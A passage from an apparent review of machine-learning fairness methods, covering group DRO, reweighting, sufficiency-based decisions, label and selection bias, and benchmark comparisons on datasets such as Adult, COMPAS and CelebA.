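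The experiments on Adult show the same trade-off. At its strongest setting, the conditional method nearly eliminated the gap in overall error but made more errors in total. All the other methods, including Edwards and Storkey's demographic-parity adversary, left a gap of about 12 points. The conditional method also achieved a small equalised-odds gap and reduced the parity gap, though by less than the demographic-parity adversary did.

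On COMPAS, the conditional method reduced all three gaps and added fewer errors than the other corrections. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that nearly half of the defendants have a positive label, so balancing the two kinds of error hardly changes what the classifier learns.

### Training for the worst cell

Group DRO, which *WILDS* applied to comments, minimises the average loss in the worst-performing cell rather than penalising gaps. Sagawa and colleagues do this by keeping a weight for each cell. For each training example, they multiply its cell's weight by a factor that increases with the loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to one. The algorithm then updates the network on that example in proportion to the cell's new weight. The method requires each person's gender during training but not afterwards.

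They fine-tuned ResNet50 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The table compares ordinary training (before the arrow) with group DRO (after it).

| Setting | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% → 94.7% | 41.1% → 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% → 93.5% | 37.8% → 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% → 91.8% | 25.0% → 88.3% |

Under standard settings, both networks fitted almost every training image, including those of blond men, so group DRO had little left to improve during training. Both networks still misclassified most new photographs of blond men.

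The strong penalty was a thousand times the usual one for this kind of network. It prevented the network from memorising the training images, so some had to be misclassified, and the training method affected which ones. Ordinary training correctly classified only 40.4% of the training images of blond men, which make up less than 1% of the total. Group DRO correctly classified at least 93.4% of the training images in every cell, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

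In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in the worst cell, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training. With every cell at 88.9% or above, the true-positive and false-positive gaps can each be at most 11.1 points. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%, so predictions became less accurate for people in other cells. Because the worst-off cell gained 41.1 points, this isn't levelling down in the strict sense.

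### Progress since 2019

Later methods have added little to this result on the standard test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares several of them and also introduces a harder version of CelebA, in which the blond men wear glasses in the test set but not in the training set.

| Method | Worst cell, standard CelebA | Worst cell, harder version |
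|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Blending pairs of examples (LISA) | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data (DFR) | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Starting with balanced data, then adding the rest (PDE) | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The official test set has only 180 blond men, so the difference between 89.3% and 91.0% is about three photographs. The harder version separates the methods more clearly. Group DRO protects against changes in how common each cell is, but it assumes that the people within each cell stay the same, and a small training cell may not represent the people in that cell well.

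Jo and colleagues therefore train the network on the worst small change to each image's representation, as well as on the worst cell. The maximum change is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the cell, so it is about seven times as large for blond men as for women who aren't blond. The method still misclassified more than a quarter of the blond men with glasses.

Other recent work tries to do without gender labels. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, sort the blond and non-blond images separately into clusters of similar pictures. On CelebA, a later check found the clusters 98.2% pure. They then adapt an image generator to produce new pictures for each cluster, with more for the rare ones, and train the classifier on the real and generated images together. Finally, they retrain its last layer on generated images spread evenly across the clusters. The classifier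 reached 85.7% accuracy in the worst cell, a few points below group DRO with full gender labels.

### Weighting the cells

A simpler correction gives each cell a fixed weight, as in the earlier income example. For people with a positive label, the weight that makes the protected attribute and the label independent is

overall base rate / base rate of the person's group

In CelebA's training images, 14.9% of people are blond but only 2.03% of men are, so each blond man gets a weight of 14.9 / 2.03, or about 7.3. Another option is to give all four cells the same total weight, which also makes half of the weighted examples blond.

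| Cell | Training images | Weight for independence | Weight for equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 7.3 | 29.3 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| Men who are not blond | 66,874 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Women who are not blond | 71,629 | 1.12 | 0.57 |

The independence weights change the scores that the classifier learns for uncertain cases. They multiply a man's apparent odds of being blond by 7.3 / 0.87, or about 8.4. If a photograph of a man leaves a true 20% chance that he is blond, the model learns a score of about 68% and predicts blond. The weights lower a woman's odds by almost half, so a true chance of 60% becomes a score of about 45%.

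If a model learns the weighted data perfectly and can infer gender from a face, the weights have the same effect as separate thresholds for men and women. The model predicts blond for men whose true chance of being blond is above about 11% and for women whose true chance is above about 65%. If the weights make the cells equal instead, each group's threshold is its base rate, 2% for men and 24% for women.

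Thresholds from equal weighting give the fewest errors when the test data also have cells of equal size, as in one version of CelebA used by *HSFM*. The official test images keep the link between gender and hair colour, so the same thresholds lower average accuracy there. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the cells equally by drawing examples from each one equally often. Accuracy in the worst cell rose from 47.8% to 83.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%.

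Weighting doesn't produce demographic parity on the official test images either, because even a perfect classifier has a parity gap of about 18 points there.

Group DRO did better than equal weighting in the worst cell (88.9% against 83.3%), but the difference was ten photographs. Its advantage was clearer on a text task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Group DRO reached 77.7% in the worst cell, while equal weighting reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training. Group DRO adjusts its weights to how hard each cell is to learn, whereas fixed weights reflect only how rare the cell is. Neither method has much effect on a network that memorises its training data.

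### Methods that aim at sufficiency

Sufficiency conditions on the prediction instead of the label. For yes-or-no predictions, it requires the groups to have the same precision, p, and the same false omission rate, q, which is the share of rejected people who have a positive label. In each group,

base rate = selection rate × p + (1 − selection rate) × q

If p and q are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

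parity gap = base-rate gap / (p − q)

Since p − q can't exceed one, a classifier that satisfies sufficiency has a parity gap at least as large as the base-rate gap. Under equalised odds, the parity gap is at most as large as the base-rate gap.

A classifier can miss most high-earning women even when its predictions imply the same chance of a high income for both sexes. Suppose a classifier on Adult has a precision of 60% and a false omission rate of 10% for both sexes. It must select 42% of the men and 2.6% of the women, a parity gap of 39 points. It finds 81% of the high-earning men but only 14% of the high-earning women.

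#### Choosing the training examples

*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) looks for a subset of the training data on which ordinary training produces a classifier that comes close to satisfying sufficiency. The method starts by giving every example the same probability of selection, then repeats three steps.

1. Draw a subset of the examples according to their probabilities.
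2. Train a network on the subset in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the network's invariant risk, the criterion that Adragna and colleagues used on comments, with the protected groups in place of separate training sets. Then adjust the probabilities to favour subsets with lower risk.

Over time, most of the probabilities approach zero or one. The table compares five-run averages for this method, ordinary training, and a reweighting method based on demographic parity. The sufficiency gap is the average of the groups' differences in precision and in false omission rate.

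| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary, parity-based, sufficiency-based | Sufficiency gap in points: ordinary, parity-based, sufficiency-based |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 76.8%, 75.6%, 76.3% | 17.3, 12.8, 2.8 |
| CelebA, Blond Hair | 95.6%, 95.0%, 95.3% | 21.0, 19.7, 4.5 |
| Adult | 83.1%, 82.0%, 82.7% | 16.0, 23.0, 3.6 |
| COMPAS | 65.2%, 65.9%, 64.7% | 27.6, 28.5, 6.8 |

The sufficiency gap fell by about three-quarters or more on every dataset, and accuracy fell by at most half a point. The parity-based method clearly widened the gap only on Adult, although Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues say it tends to do so. The increase on COMPAS was much smaller than the variation between runs, and the gap narrowed on the other two datasets.

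By the end of one CelebA training run, blond and dark-haired men each had about 20% of the total weight, and blond and dark-haired women about 30% each. The weighting had therefore made hair colour independent of gender, which the method doesn't require. Such weights should favour equalised odds over sufficiency when the test images keep their natural base rates. For example, if a classifier had a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both genders, about 85% of the women it called blond would be blond, but only 27% of the men it called blond would be. It is hard to see how a network trained with these weights could have a sufficiency gap of only 4.5 points.

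#### Turning calibrated scores into decisions

Ordinary training often produces scores that nearly satisfy sufficiency, but decisions made by applying one cut-off to those scores usually don't. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) find the most accurate yes-or-no decisions that satisfy it. They assume that the scores take a limited number of values and that each value corresponds to the same chance of a positive label in every group.

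Each group has a set of possible pairs of precision and false omission rate. At a given selection rate, choosing the people with the highest scores gives the highest precision and the lowest false omission rate. Mixing in random selections moves both values towards the group's base rate. Sufficiency requires both groups to have the same pair, and the most accurate pair possible for both lies on the edge of the overlap between their sets. At that point, at least one group has a score cut-off, with random decisions, if any, only for people exactly on it. The other group usually needs a cut-off combined with more random selection.

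On US credit scores, the most accurate decisions without a fairness condition were right 88.2% of the time. Among applicants predicted to repay, 91% of white applicants and 79% of Black applicants did so. Requiring sufficiency raised the rate for Black applicants to 91%, equal to the rate for white applicants, and lowered accuracy to 86.8%. On ACSIncome data from California, requiring sufficiency lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.7% and left gaps between groups of less than half a percentage point in precision and in false omission rate.

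On COMPAS, the best rule flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more out of 10. For white defendants, the nearest simple rule would flag scores of 6 or more, but the exact solution requires deciding some cases at random. A white defendant may therefore be flagged while another white defendant with a higher score is not.

Sufficiency has this drawback in general, but demographic parity doesn't. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proved for continuous scores that, in every group but one, the best decisions under sufficiency select some people over higher-scoring members of the same group.

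The problem gets harder with more groups, because sometimes no single pair of values is possible for all of them. The conflict with equalised odds also remains. Benger and Ligett's method can search the decisions that satisfy sufficiency for those closest to equalised odds, and they report that these decisions are often nearly as accurate as the best ones. Someone still has to choose which criterion matters more.

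### Attribute data and wrong labels

The methods differ in when they need people's protected attributes, which matters where privacy law restricts collecting them.

| Method | To train or adjust the model | To decide about a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Two adversaries (Zhao and colleagues) | yes | no |
| Group DRO and cell weights | yes | no |
| Generated images (Luo and colleagues) | no | no |
| Decisions from calibrated scores (Benger and Ligett) | yes | yes |

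A method that trains without attribute data still needs some for testing, because measuring accuracy for blond men requires knowing which blond people are men.

All of these methods also rely on recorded labels, and mistakes do the most damage in small cells. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of the men without blond hair as blond, about 670 images, nearly half of the 1,387 recorded blond men, would be mislabelled, and equal weighting would count each of them 29 times. The same error rate among women would affect only about 3% of the recorded blond women.

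Methods that look for rare cases by their high loss have a similar problem, since mislabelled images also have a high loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights without using the loss. The method compares each training image with a small set of images whose labels and genders are known to be correct, and gives rare cells in that set more weight. A training image gets more weight if it resembles the images in this set that have the same label. A mislabelled image tends to resemble them less, so it gets less weight. The method was more robust than earlier ones when the wrong labels were concentrated in the rare cells.

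The approach depends on having some correct labels to compare with. People can recheck a photograph's label by eye, but the COMPAS records don't show who reoffended without being arrested. A classifier with equalised odds on those records has equal error rates across races for predicting rearrest, but its error rates for predicting reoffending may still differ.

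## Is demographic parity the right correction when the labels are biased?

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must disagree with some of the recorded labels, and each disagreement counts as an error. But if the labels understate one group's merit or overstate its risk, some of these disagreements correct mistakes in the labels, and the classifier with the highest measured accuracy reproduces the bias most closely.

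*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used US health-care algorithm that treated health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. The cost records may have been correct, but cost was the wrong label for health needs.

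The parity gap doesn't use the label, so label bias can't distort it, whereas equalised odds and sufficiency both treat the recorded label as the truth. But the argument for parity needs the assumption that the groups would have the same base rate if the labels were right.

### Where the dependence comes from

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, distinguish the recorded label from the condition it is meant to record. Using this distinction, they describe three ways groups can differ and illustrate them with medical images.

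- Presentation: the same condition looks different in different groups. For example, clinics in different places may refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease.
- Prevalence: the condition is more common in one group, perhaps because of unequal access to health care.
- Annotation: the same condition leads to different labels. This can happen if a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and does so less reliably in some languages.

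A difference in presentation can cause gaps in error rates, but a base-rate gap requires a difference in prevalence or annotation.

#### Income

The income gap mainly reflects a difference in prevalence. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) say in *ABCFair* that data from the American Community Survey contain no label bias, though other biases remain. This is reasonable if the label is used only to record income, since men did earn more than women on average, although some people may have misreported their incomes. But if a company uses income as a proxy for ability, the labels can be biased even when the incomes are correct. If employers pay women less for equal work, a smaller share of women than of equally able men will pass the income cut-off.

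#### Rearrest

In COMPAS, the recorded base rates are 52.9% for Black defendants and 40.0% for the others, and both prevalence and annotation could contribute to this gap. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) cites evidence that arrest rates for some alleged crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates. We can't tell from the COMPAS records how much of the gap this explains. If 60% of defendants in both groups reoffended, the recorded rates would mean that the police rearrested 88% of the Black reoffenders and 67% of the others. The records would look the same if reoffenders in both groups were equally likely to be rearrested but the groups reoffended at different rates.

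#### Attractiveness

The Attractive label in CelebA records annotators' taste, so no set of labels is the true one. Other annotators might have chosen fewer women or more men. If the aim is to predict these annotators' taste, the 40-point gap is part of what the classifier should learn. Someone who thinks a judgement of looks shouldn't favour either gender can still ask for parity, but as a goal in itself rather than a way to recover true labels. Part of the gap may also come from who becomes a celebrity, if looks matter more to women's careers than to men's.

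#### Toxicity and the identity of raters

Toxicity is also a judgement, but the people a comment targets may have a better claim than others to make it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) asked three pools of US raters to label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African American people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and the rest were neutral. Five raters from each pool labelled each comment.

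For about 12% of the comments, the average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Chance would produce some differences this large with only five ratings per pool. But 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

The disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. A change in odds that small would move the 27.5% base rate for comments that mention LGBTQ people by about one percentage point. The pools differed more over threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's.

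So rater identity affects which comments get a toxic label more than how many do. Equalising the number of flagged comments wouldn't fix that. The study may also understate the differences, because raters had to give the expected answer to at least 75% of the screening questions. However, those questions avoided ambiguous cases about the two identities.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the right classifier

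Blum and Stangl ask when training on biased data under a fairness constraint yields the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. They assume this classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share, η, of each, with its errors spread at random, so the true base rates are equal. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the data, and each of its truly positive members is labeled negative with probability ν.

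They prove that equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates, recovers the best classifier under a condition that, for mislabelling alone, simplifies to

r × ν < (1 − 2η) / (2 × (1 − η))

If the features determine the true label, η is zero and the right-hand side is one half. If the best classifier is wrong about 20% of people, the right-hand side is 0.375.

Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate even for mislabelling, but their worked counterexample has missing records instead. Sharma and Deshpande derived the condition under which parity recovers the best classifier. With mislabelling alone, this condition simplifies to the same inequality. Changing a label doesn't change anyone's features, so a classifier that selects 30% of each group in the unbiased data also does so in the biased data.

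#### Two worked cases

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are qualified for a job, and the features identify them perfectly. The records mislabel 60% of the qualified women as unqualified, so only 120 women have a positive label. A qualified woman then has a 40% chance of a positive label, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way rejects every woman.

Here r × ν is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, which is below one half. The best classifier under demographic parity selects all 300 qualified men and all 300 qualified women. Its accuracy is lower than that of ordinary training when measured against the records (91% versus 94%), but higher when measured against the truth (100% versus 85%).

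Suppose only 100 of the women are qualified, and the records again mislabel 60% of them. Demographic parity would then require rejecting qualified men or selecting unqualified women.

| Training | Real errors, 300 qualified women | Real errors, 100 qualified women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 200 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0 |

With unequal true base rates, parity doubles the number of real errors even though the labels are badly biased against women. Equal opportunity still finds the right answer, because random mislabelling doesn't change the share of recorded positives that a classifier finds. (This success beyond the theorem's assumptions depends on the perfect features.)

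The size of the disadvantaged group matters because the other group's correct labels have to outweigh the wrong ones. If the true base rates were equal but women made up 90% of the data, r × ν would be 0.54. The best classifier under either constraint would then reject everyone, because selecting the qualified people would add more recorded errors among women than it removed among men.

Equalised odds fails in the first case because it rules out a classifier that selects exactly the qualified people. That classifier has a false-positive rate of zero for men, but 180 of the women it selects count as false positives under the recorded labels.

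### When records are missing

Labels can be correct while the dataset is unrepresentative, a problem called selection bias. Favier and colleagues suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible example. To choose whom to audit, the tax administration trained a system on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch nationals for the same fraud, the data would contain too many fraudulent foreign nationals and too few fraudulent Dutch nationals.

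Demographic parity can overcorrect on such data. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women are qualified, but half of the qualified women are missing from the records. The dataset then has 750 women, of whom 250 are qualified. A perfect classifier selects 50% of the men and 33% of the recorded women, so it violates parity. The most accurate way to satisfy parity in the dataset is to select 375 women, including 125 who are unqualified. Applied to the whole population, the same rule selects 62.5% of women and 50% of men.

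The following table shows which criteria the truly best classifier satisfies on the biased data, under Blum and Stangl's assumptions.

| Criterion | Positives mislabelled as negative | Positives missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | yes | no |
| Equal opportunity | yes | yes |
| Equalised odds | no | yes |

Reweighting can correct either problem alone, but it can fail when both occur together. In the last example, giving each remaining qualified woman a weight of two restores the true proportions. Now suppose 300 of 1,200 women are qualified, but the data omit two-thirds of the unqualified women and mislabel half of the qualified ones. The data then contain 150 positives among 600 women, or 25%, which equals the true rate. If the men's rate is also 25%, the base-rate gap is zero and reweighting changes nothing. Yet a woman who looks qualified has only a 50% chance of a positive label,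 and with slightly more mislabelling, a classifier trained in the ordinary way would reject every woman.

Favier and colleagues tested several corrections on artificial data in which the true label was independent of the protected attribute. An adversary did best overall when they added label bias, but it did poorly under selection bias and put one group at a disadvantage. Reweighting should have done well under selection bias, but it did worse than they expected. They suspect their random forest was not very sensitive to the weights.

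### Could the data have come from an equal world?

Parity succeeds when the true base rates are equal and mislabelling caused the gap, so it would help to know whether a dataset meets both conditions. Favier and colleagues show that some datasets can't, assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. One of their invented datasets has the following counts.

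| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Every man with a doctorate has a positive label, so the records can't be mislabelling qualified men at random. Every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative label, so they can't be mislabelling unqualified men either. The true rate for men must be 71%. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so the records mislabel at most a third of qualified women, and the true rate for women is at most 27% / 0.67, or about 41%. The true rates can't be equal. (This assumes that qualified people are more likely than unqualified ones to have a positive label.)

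In general, a group's true base rate must lie between two limits:

lower limit = 1 − (1 − recorded base rate) / (highest chance of a negative label)

upper limit = (recorded base rate) / (highest chance of a positive label)

The highest chance is for the combination of features that makes that label most likely within the group. If the two groups' ranges don't overlap, this kind of label bias can't have turned equal base rates into the recorded ones.

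Adult probably fails the test. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network misclassified 8.0% of women, whereas selecting none would have misclassified 11.3%. More than half of the women it selected must therefore have had high incomes, so some women have a more than 50% chance of a positive label. This means the women's true base rate must be below 22.6%. For the men's range to extend that low, no combination of features could give a man more than an 89% chance of a low income, but the chance for male teenagers is probably higher.

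COMPAS might pass, because rearrest is harder to predict. If the highest chance is the same for both groups and both outcomes, the ranges overlap as long as that chance is at most about 87%. Narla's model was right about only 68.6% of defendants, so the highest chance may be that low, though a few defendants with very long criminal records could exceed 87%. Passing would show only that label bias could explain the gap.

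The test has two large gaps. It can miss mislabelling that depends on other features. Favier and colleagues also prove that selection bias can never be ruled out, because some pattern of missing records could always have produced the data from a world with equal base rates.

The result also depends on what "equal" means. Favier and colleagues consider a second kind of equal world, in which men and women with the same features have the same chance of a positive label. The invented dataset above is consistent with label bias in that world. At each degree level, women receive positive labels at two-thirds of the men's rate, as they would if a third of the qualified women were mislabelled. Under this view, part of the overall gap is legitimate because fewer of the women have higher degrees, so full demographic parity would overcorrect.

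### Tests with better labels

The theory predicts that a fairness correction can look harmful when judged against biased labels and helpful when judged against true ones. Defrance and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 856 students with two labels each. One label records whether people who saw some of the student's details guessed that the student would succeed, and the other records whether the student did. The researchers trained models on the guesses, with and without fairness corrections, and measured accuracy against both labels.

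Fairer models were, as usual, less accurate when measured against the guesses, but they were more accurate when measured against the actual outcomes. Methods that looked better in the usual comparison also did worse on the actual outcomes, so a researcher with only the guesses would have tended to choose the wrong method.

This is direct evidence that the trade-off with accuracy can reverse, but it comes from one small dataset. The guesses resemble a recruiter's first impressions more than they resemble census incomes. Defrance and colleagues note that the actual outcomes probably still contain some bias and that datasets with two labels are rare.

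Most other tests create the bias artificially. *De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (2022) treats the recorded labels in Adult and COMPAS as clean, because nobody can observe the ideal ones. It changes up to 45% of positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group, does the reverse in the privileged group, and leaves the test data unaltered. In such tests, the labels treated as true keep their original base-rate gap, so a method that reaches full parity must get some of them wrong.

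This may explain a result in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021), which compared two fairness methods with two methods designed for noisy labels. The fairness methods had smaller violations but lower F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate). The paper concludes that the fairness methods reached fairness partly by moving predictions away from the true labels.

#### Fair representations in medical imaging

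In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied methods that aim to remove the protected attribute from a model's internal representation, as Edwards and Storkey's adversary does. They call such a method effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the test labels.

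They prove that no method can both hide the protected attribute and improve accuracy when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. An ideal ordinary model uses group information only if it helps predict the training labels. If the test labels follow the same pattern, that information helps predict them too, so removing it lowers accuracy. Hiding the attribute can therefore improve accuracy only if the training data contain a bias that the test data don't.

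To test that situation, Jones and colleagues used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye photographs, with eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and altered one group's training data by dropping examples, corrupting images or changing labels. They compared methods on unaltered test images over 660 training runs.

The adversary helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias was in presentation and the images clearly revealed the group. It gave little benefit when the bias was in prevalence or annotation. This counts against the argument from biased labels, but it doesn't contradict the recovery theorems, which assume equal true base rates and the best possible classifier under the constraint. Either assumption may fail for an adversary trained on real medical images.

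How much label bias harms ordinary training also depends on how easily a model can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker describe an experiment that mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy fell more when the group was easy to identify than when it was hard to identify. In the latter case the drop wasn't significant, because the model applied what it had learned from the other group's correct labels. Faces in CelebA usually reveal gender, so a network trained on them could easily learn a separate, biased standard for each gender.

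### Choosing a criterion without the true labels

Fairness measures can't identify the cause of a gap. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) added known biases to records of about 130,000 US citizens and calculated six measures, including the parity gap and the true-positive gap. When the true base rates differed by race, all six indicated substantial bias even in the version with no added bias. Adding label bias barely changed most of them.

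Jones and Glocker's "no fair lunch" argument is that, for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the records equally well but call for different corrections. Every correction therefore relies on assumptions about how the data arose.

Researchers can look for suspicious labels without knowing the true ones. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) train models to outline objects in images using part of a dataset, then flag labels in the rest that contradict the models' confident predictions. They count these suspected errors separately for each group and describe the results as proxy estimates, because a disagreement may be the model's mistake. The method can also miss a consistent labelling bias, because a model can learn the bias and then rarely disagree with the labels.

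Evidence from outside the dataset can better show whether the true base rates are likely to be equal, and whether the records contain wrong labels or omit some people altogether. For COMPAS, this could be a survey that asks people about offences for which they were never arrested. For Civil Comments, it could be ratings from the people the comments mention.

Even with perfect labels, whether to enforce demographic parity would remain a moral question, because a true difference between groups can result from injustice. If a disease is more common in one group because of poor access to health care, a screening program that enforced equal rates of positive predictions would miss sick people in that group. If discrimination has kept one group's incomes low, a lender deciding who can repay a loan today and a charity deciding whom to train for better-paid work could reasonably treat the income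 gap in opposite ways.

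## What can a comparison of methods on these datasets show?

Papers on fairness corrections usually compare methods in a table of accuracy and parity gap. When the label depends on the protected attribute, a useless classifier can look fairer in such a table than an excellent one. On Adult, a perfect classifier has a parity gap of 19.7 points. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has a parity gap of zero, and its accuracy is still about 75% because most incomes in the dataset are low.

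Accuracy and the parity gap also don't show who gains from a correction. In the earlier example with 1,000 men, 1,000 women and a perfect ranking, a classifier that selects 11.3% of each sex makes 197 errors, all on men. One that selects 31% of each also makes 197 errors, but all on women. Both have a parity gap of zero and an accuracy of about 90%, so their rows in the table would be identical.

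### Good scores from bad predictions

Some results on real benchmarks are close to those of the constant classifier. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) tested four methods that change the training data. One of them, Learned Fair Representations, produces a simplified version of the data with new labels. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, it changed all 300 "bad credit" labels to "good credit", which closed the base-rate gap. On COMPAS, it cut the number of favourable labels from 2,795 to 161. The base-rate gap fell from 13.5 points to 0.8 because the favourable label became rare in both groups, but the ratio between their rates stayed at 0.79.

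*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports similar cases for images. The table shows some of its results for the label Wavy Hair in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. A parity score of 100 means equal selection rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, worse-off gender | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 83.8% | 67.2 |
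| Ordinary training on randomly altered images | 86.7% | 83.9% | 67.4 |
| Penalty on group gaps (GapReg) | 85.6% | 83.2% | 75.9 |
| Another such penalty (MCDP) | 80.3% | 77.1% | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B, without training on CelebA | 44.8% | 32.7% | 91.9 |

LLaVA, an older vision-language model, was right about fewer than half of the faces when asked whether the person had wavy hair, but its parity score was far better than the ordinary network's. The MCDP penalty had the best parity score in the table, but it lowered accuracy by about six points for both genders, another case of levelling down.

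### Who gained on tabular data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight corrections to 32 tasks from five tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and examined the results for each group separately. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The disadvantaged group received significantly more favourable predictions in 164 of the 256 combinations of method and task, and the advantaged group received significantly fewer in 133.

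They call this a zero-sum trade-off, unlike the levelling down that Zietlow and colleagues found in images. But the average gains and losses are less balanced than "zero-sum" implies. Adversarial training lowered the advantaged group's selection rate by 2.6 points and raised the other group's by only 0.6.

Many of the added favourable predictions were wrong. A correction for equalised odds raised the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate by 2.5 points on average and its false-positive rate by 5.7. The added predictions may still help the people who receive them, but a table that reports only the parity gap would not show how many were correct.

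Chen and colleagues then applied the strongest method to the disadvantaged group alone. This kept the benefit for that group and left the other group's predictions unchanged. The overall selection rate was about one point higher than when they applied it to everyone. The approach treats the groups differently by design, and although a lender that can approve more loans could use it, an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not.

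### Weak baselines and favourable test sets

A new method can look good because the researchers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. Tan and colleagues used over 10,000 GPU hours to tune every method, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Most of the specialised methods then failed to beat ordinary training reliably.

Training on randomly altered images gave the most dependable improvement, keeping or raising accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets. But it hardly changed the parity score on CelebA, so it is not a substitute for a demographic-parity correction.

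Results also depend on whether they are measured on the same data used to choose a method's settings. Tan and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on balanced data, using validation data to choose the settings. Accuracy improved for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation data, but on only two when measured on the test data.

Several methods improved both accuracy and parity on Waterbirds, where the label is the type of bird and the background stands in for the protected attribute. Tan and colleagues suspect that artificial links, like this one between bird type and background, are easier to overcome than differences between social groups, and they advise caution in using such datasets to test fairness. Accuracy and parity can also improve together because the standard Waterbirds test set balances the backgrounds within each type of bird, so a perfect classifier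 satisfies demographic parity.

### Raising the correlation in steps

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports the most systematic experiment on dependence between protected attributes and labels. The researchers trained about 3,000 models on data with varying degrees of imbalance and correlation. In one dataset, of handwritten digits, the label is whether the digit is even and the protected attribute is whether the background is blue or red.

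At the first step, half of the even digits and half of the odd digits have a blue background. At the next step, 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd digits have one, and at the last step, 1% and 99% do. Since half of all digits are even, the base-rate gap between red and blue images rises from 0 to 80 and then to 98 points. The test set always has a gap of zero.

The table gives the results at the three steps, in order.

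| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fully connected network | 95%, 81%, 56% | 2, 35, 86 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 96%, 88%, 56% | 1, 21, 88 |
| Adversary for demographic parity | 96%, 92%, 65% | 1, 15, 70 |
| Adversary for equalised odds | 96%, 92%, 65% | 1, 15, 70 |
| One adversary for each label (Zhao and colleagues) | 94%, 82%, 55% | 2, 35, 91 |
| Representation split into two parts | 91%, 71%, 51% | 2, 55, 97 |

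Every method got worse as the correlation grew. The single adversary degraded least, whether it was trained for demographic parity or equalised odds. Two other versions, each trained for a single error rate, gave similar results. At the strongest correlation, even these networks mostly classified the digit by its background.

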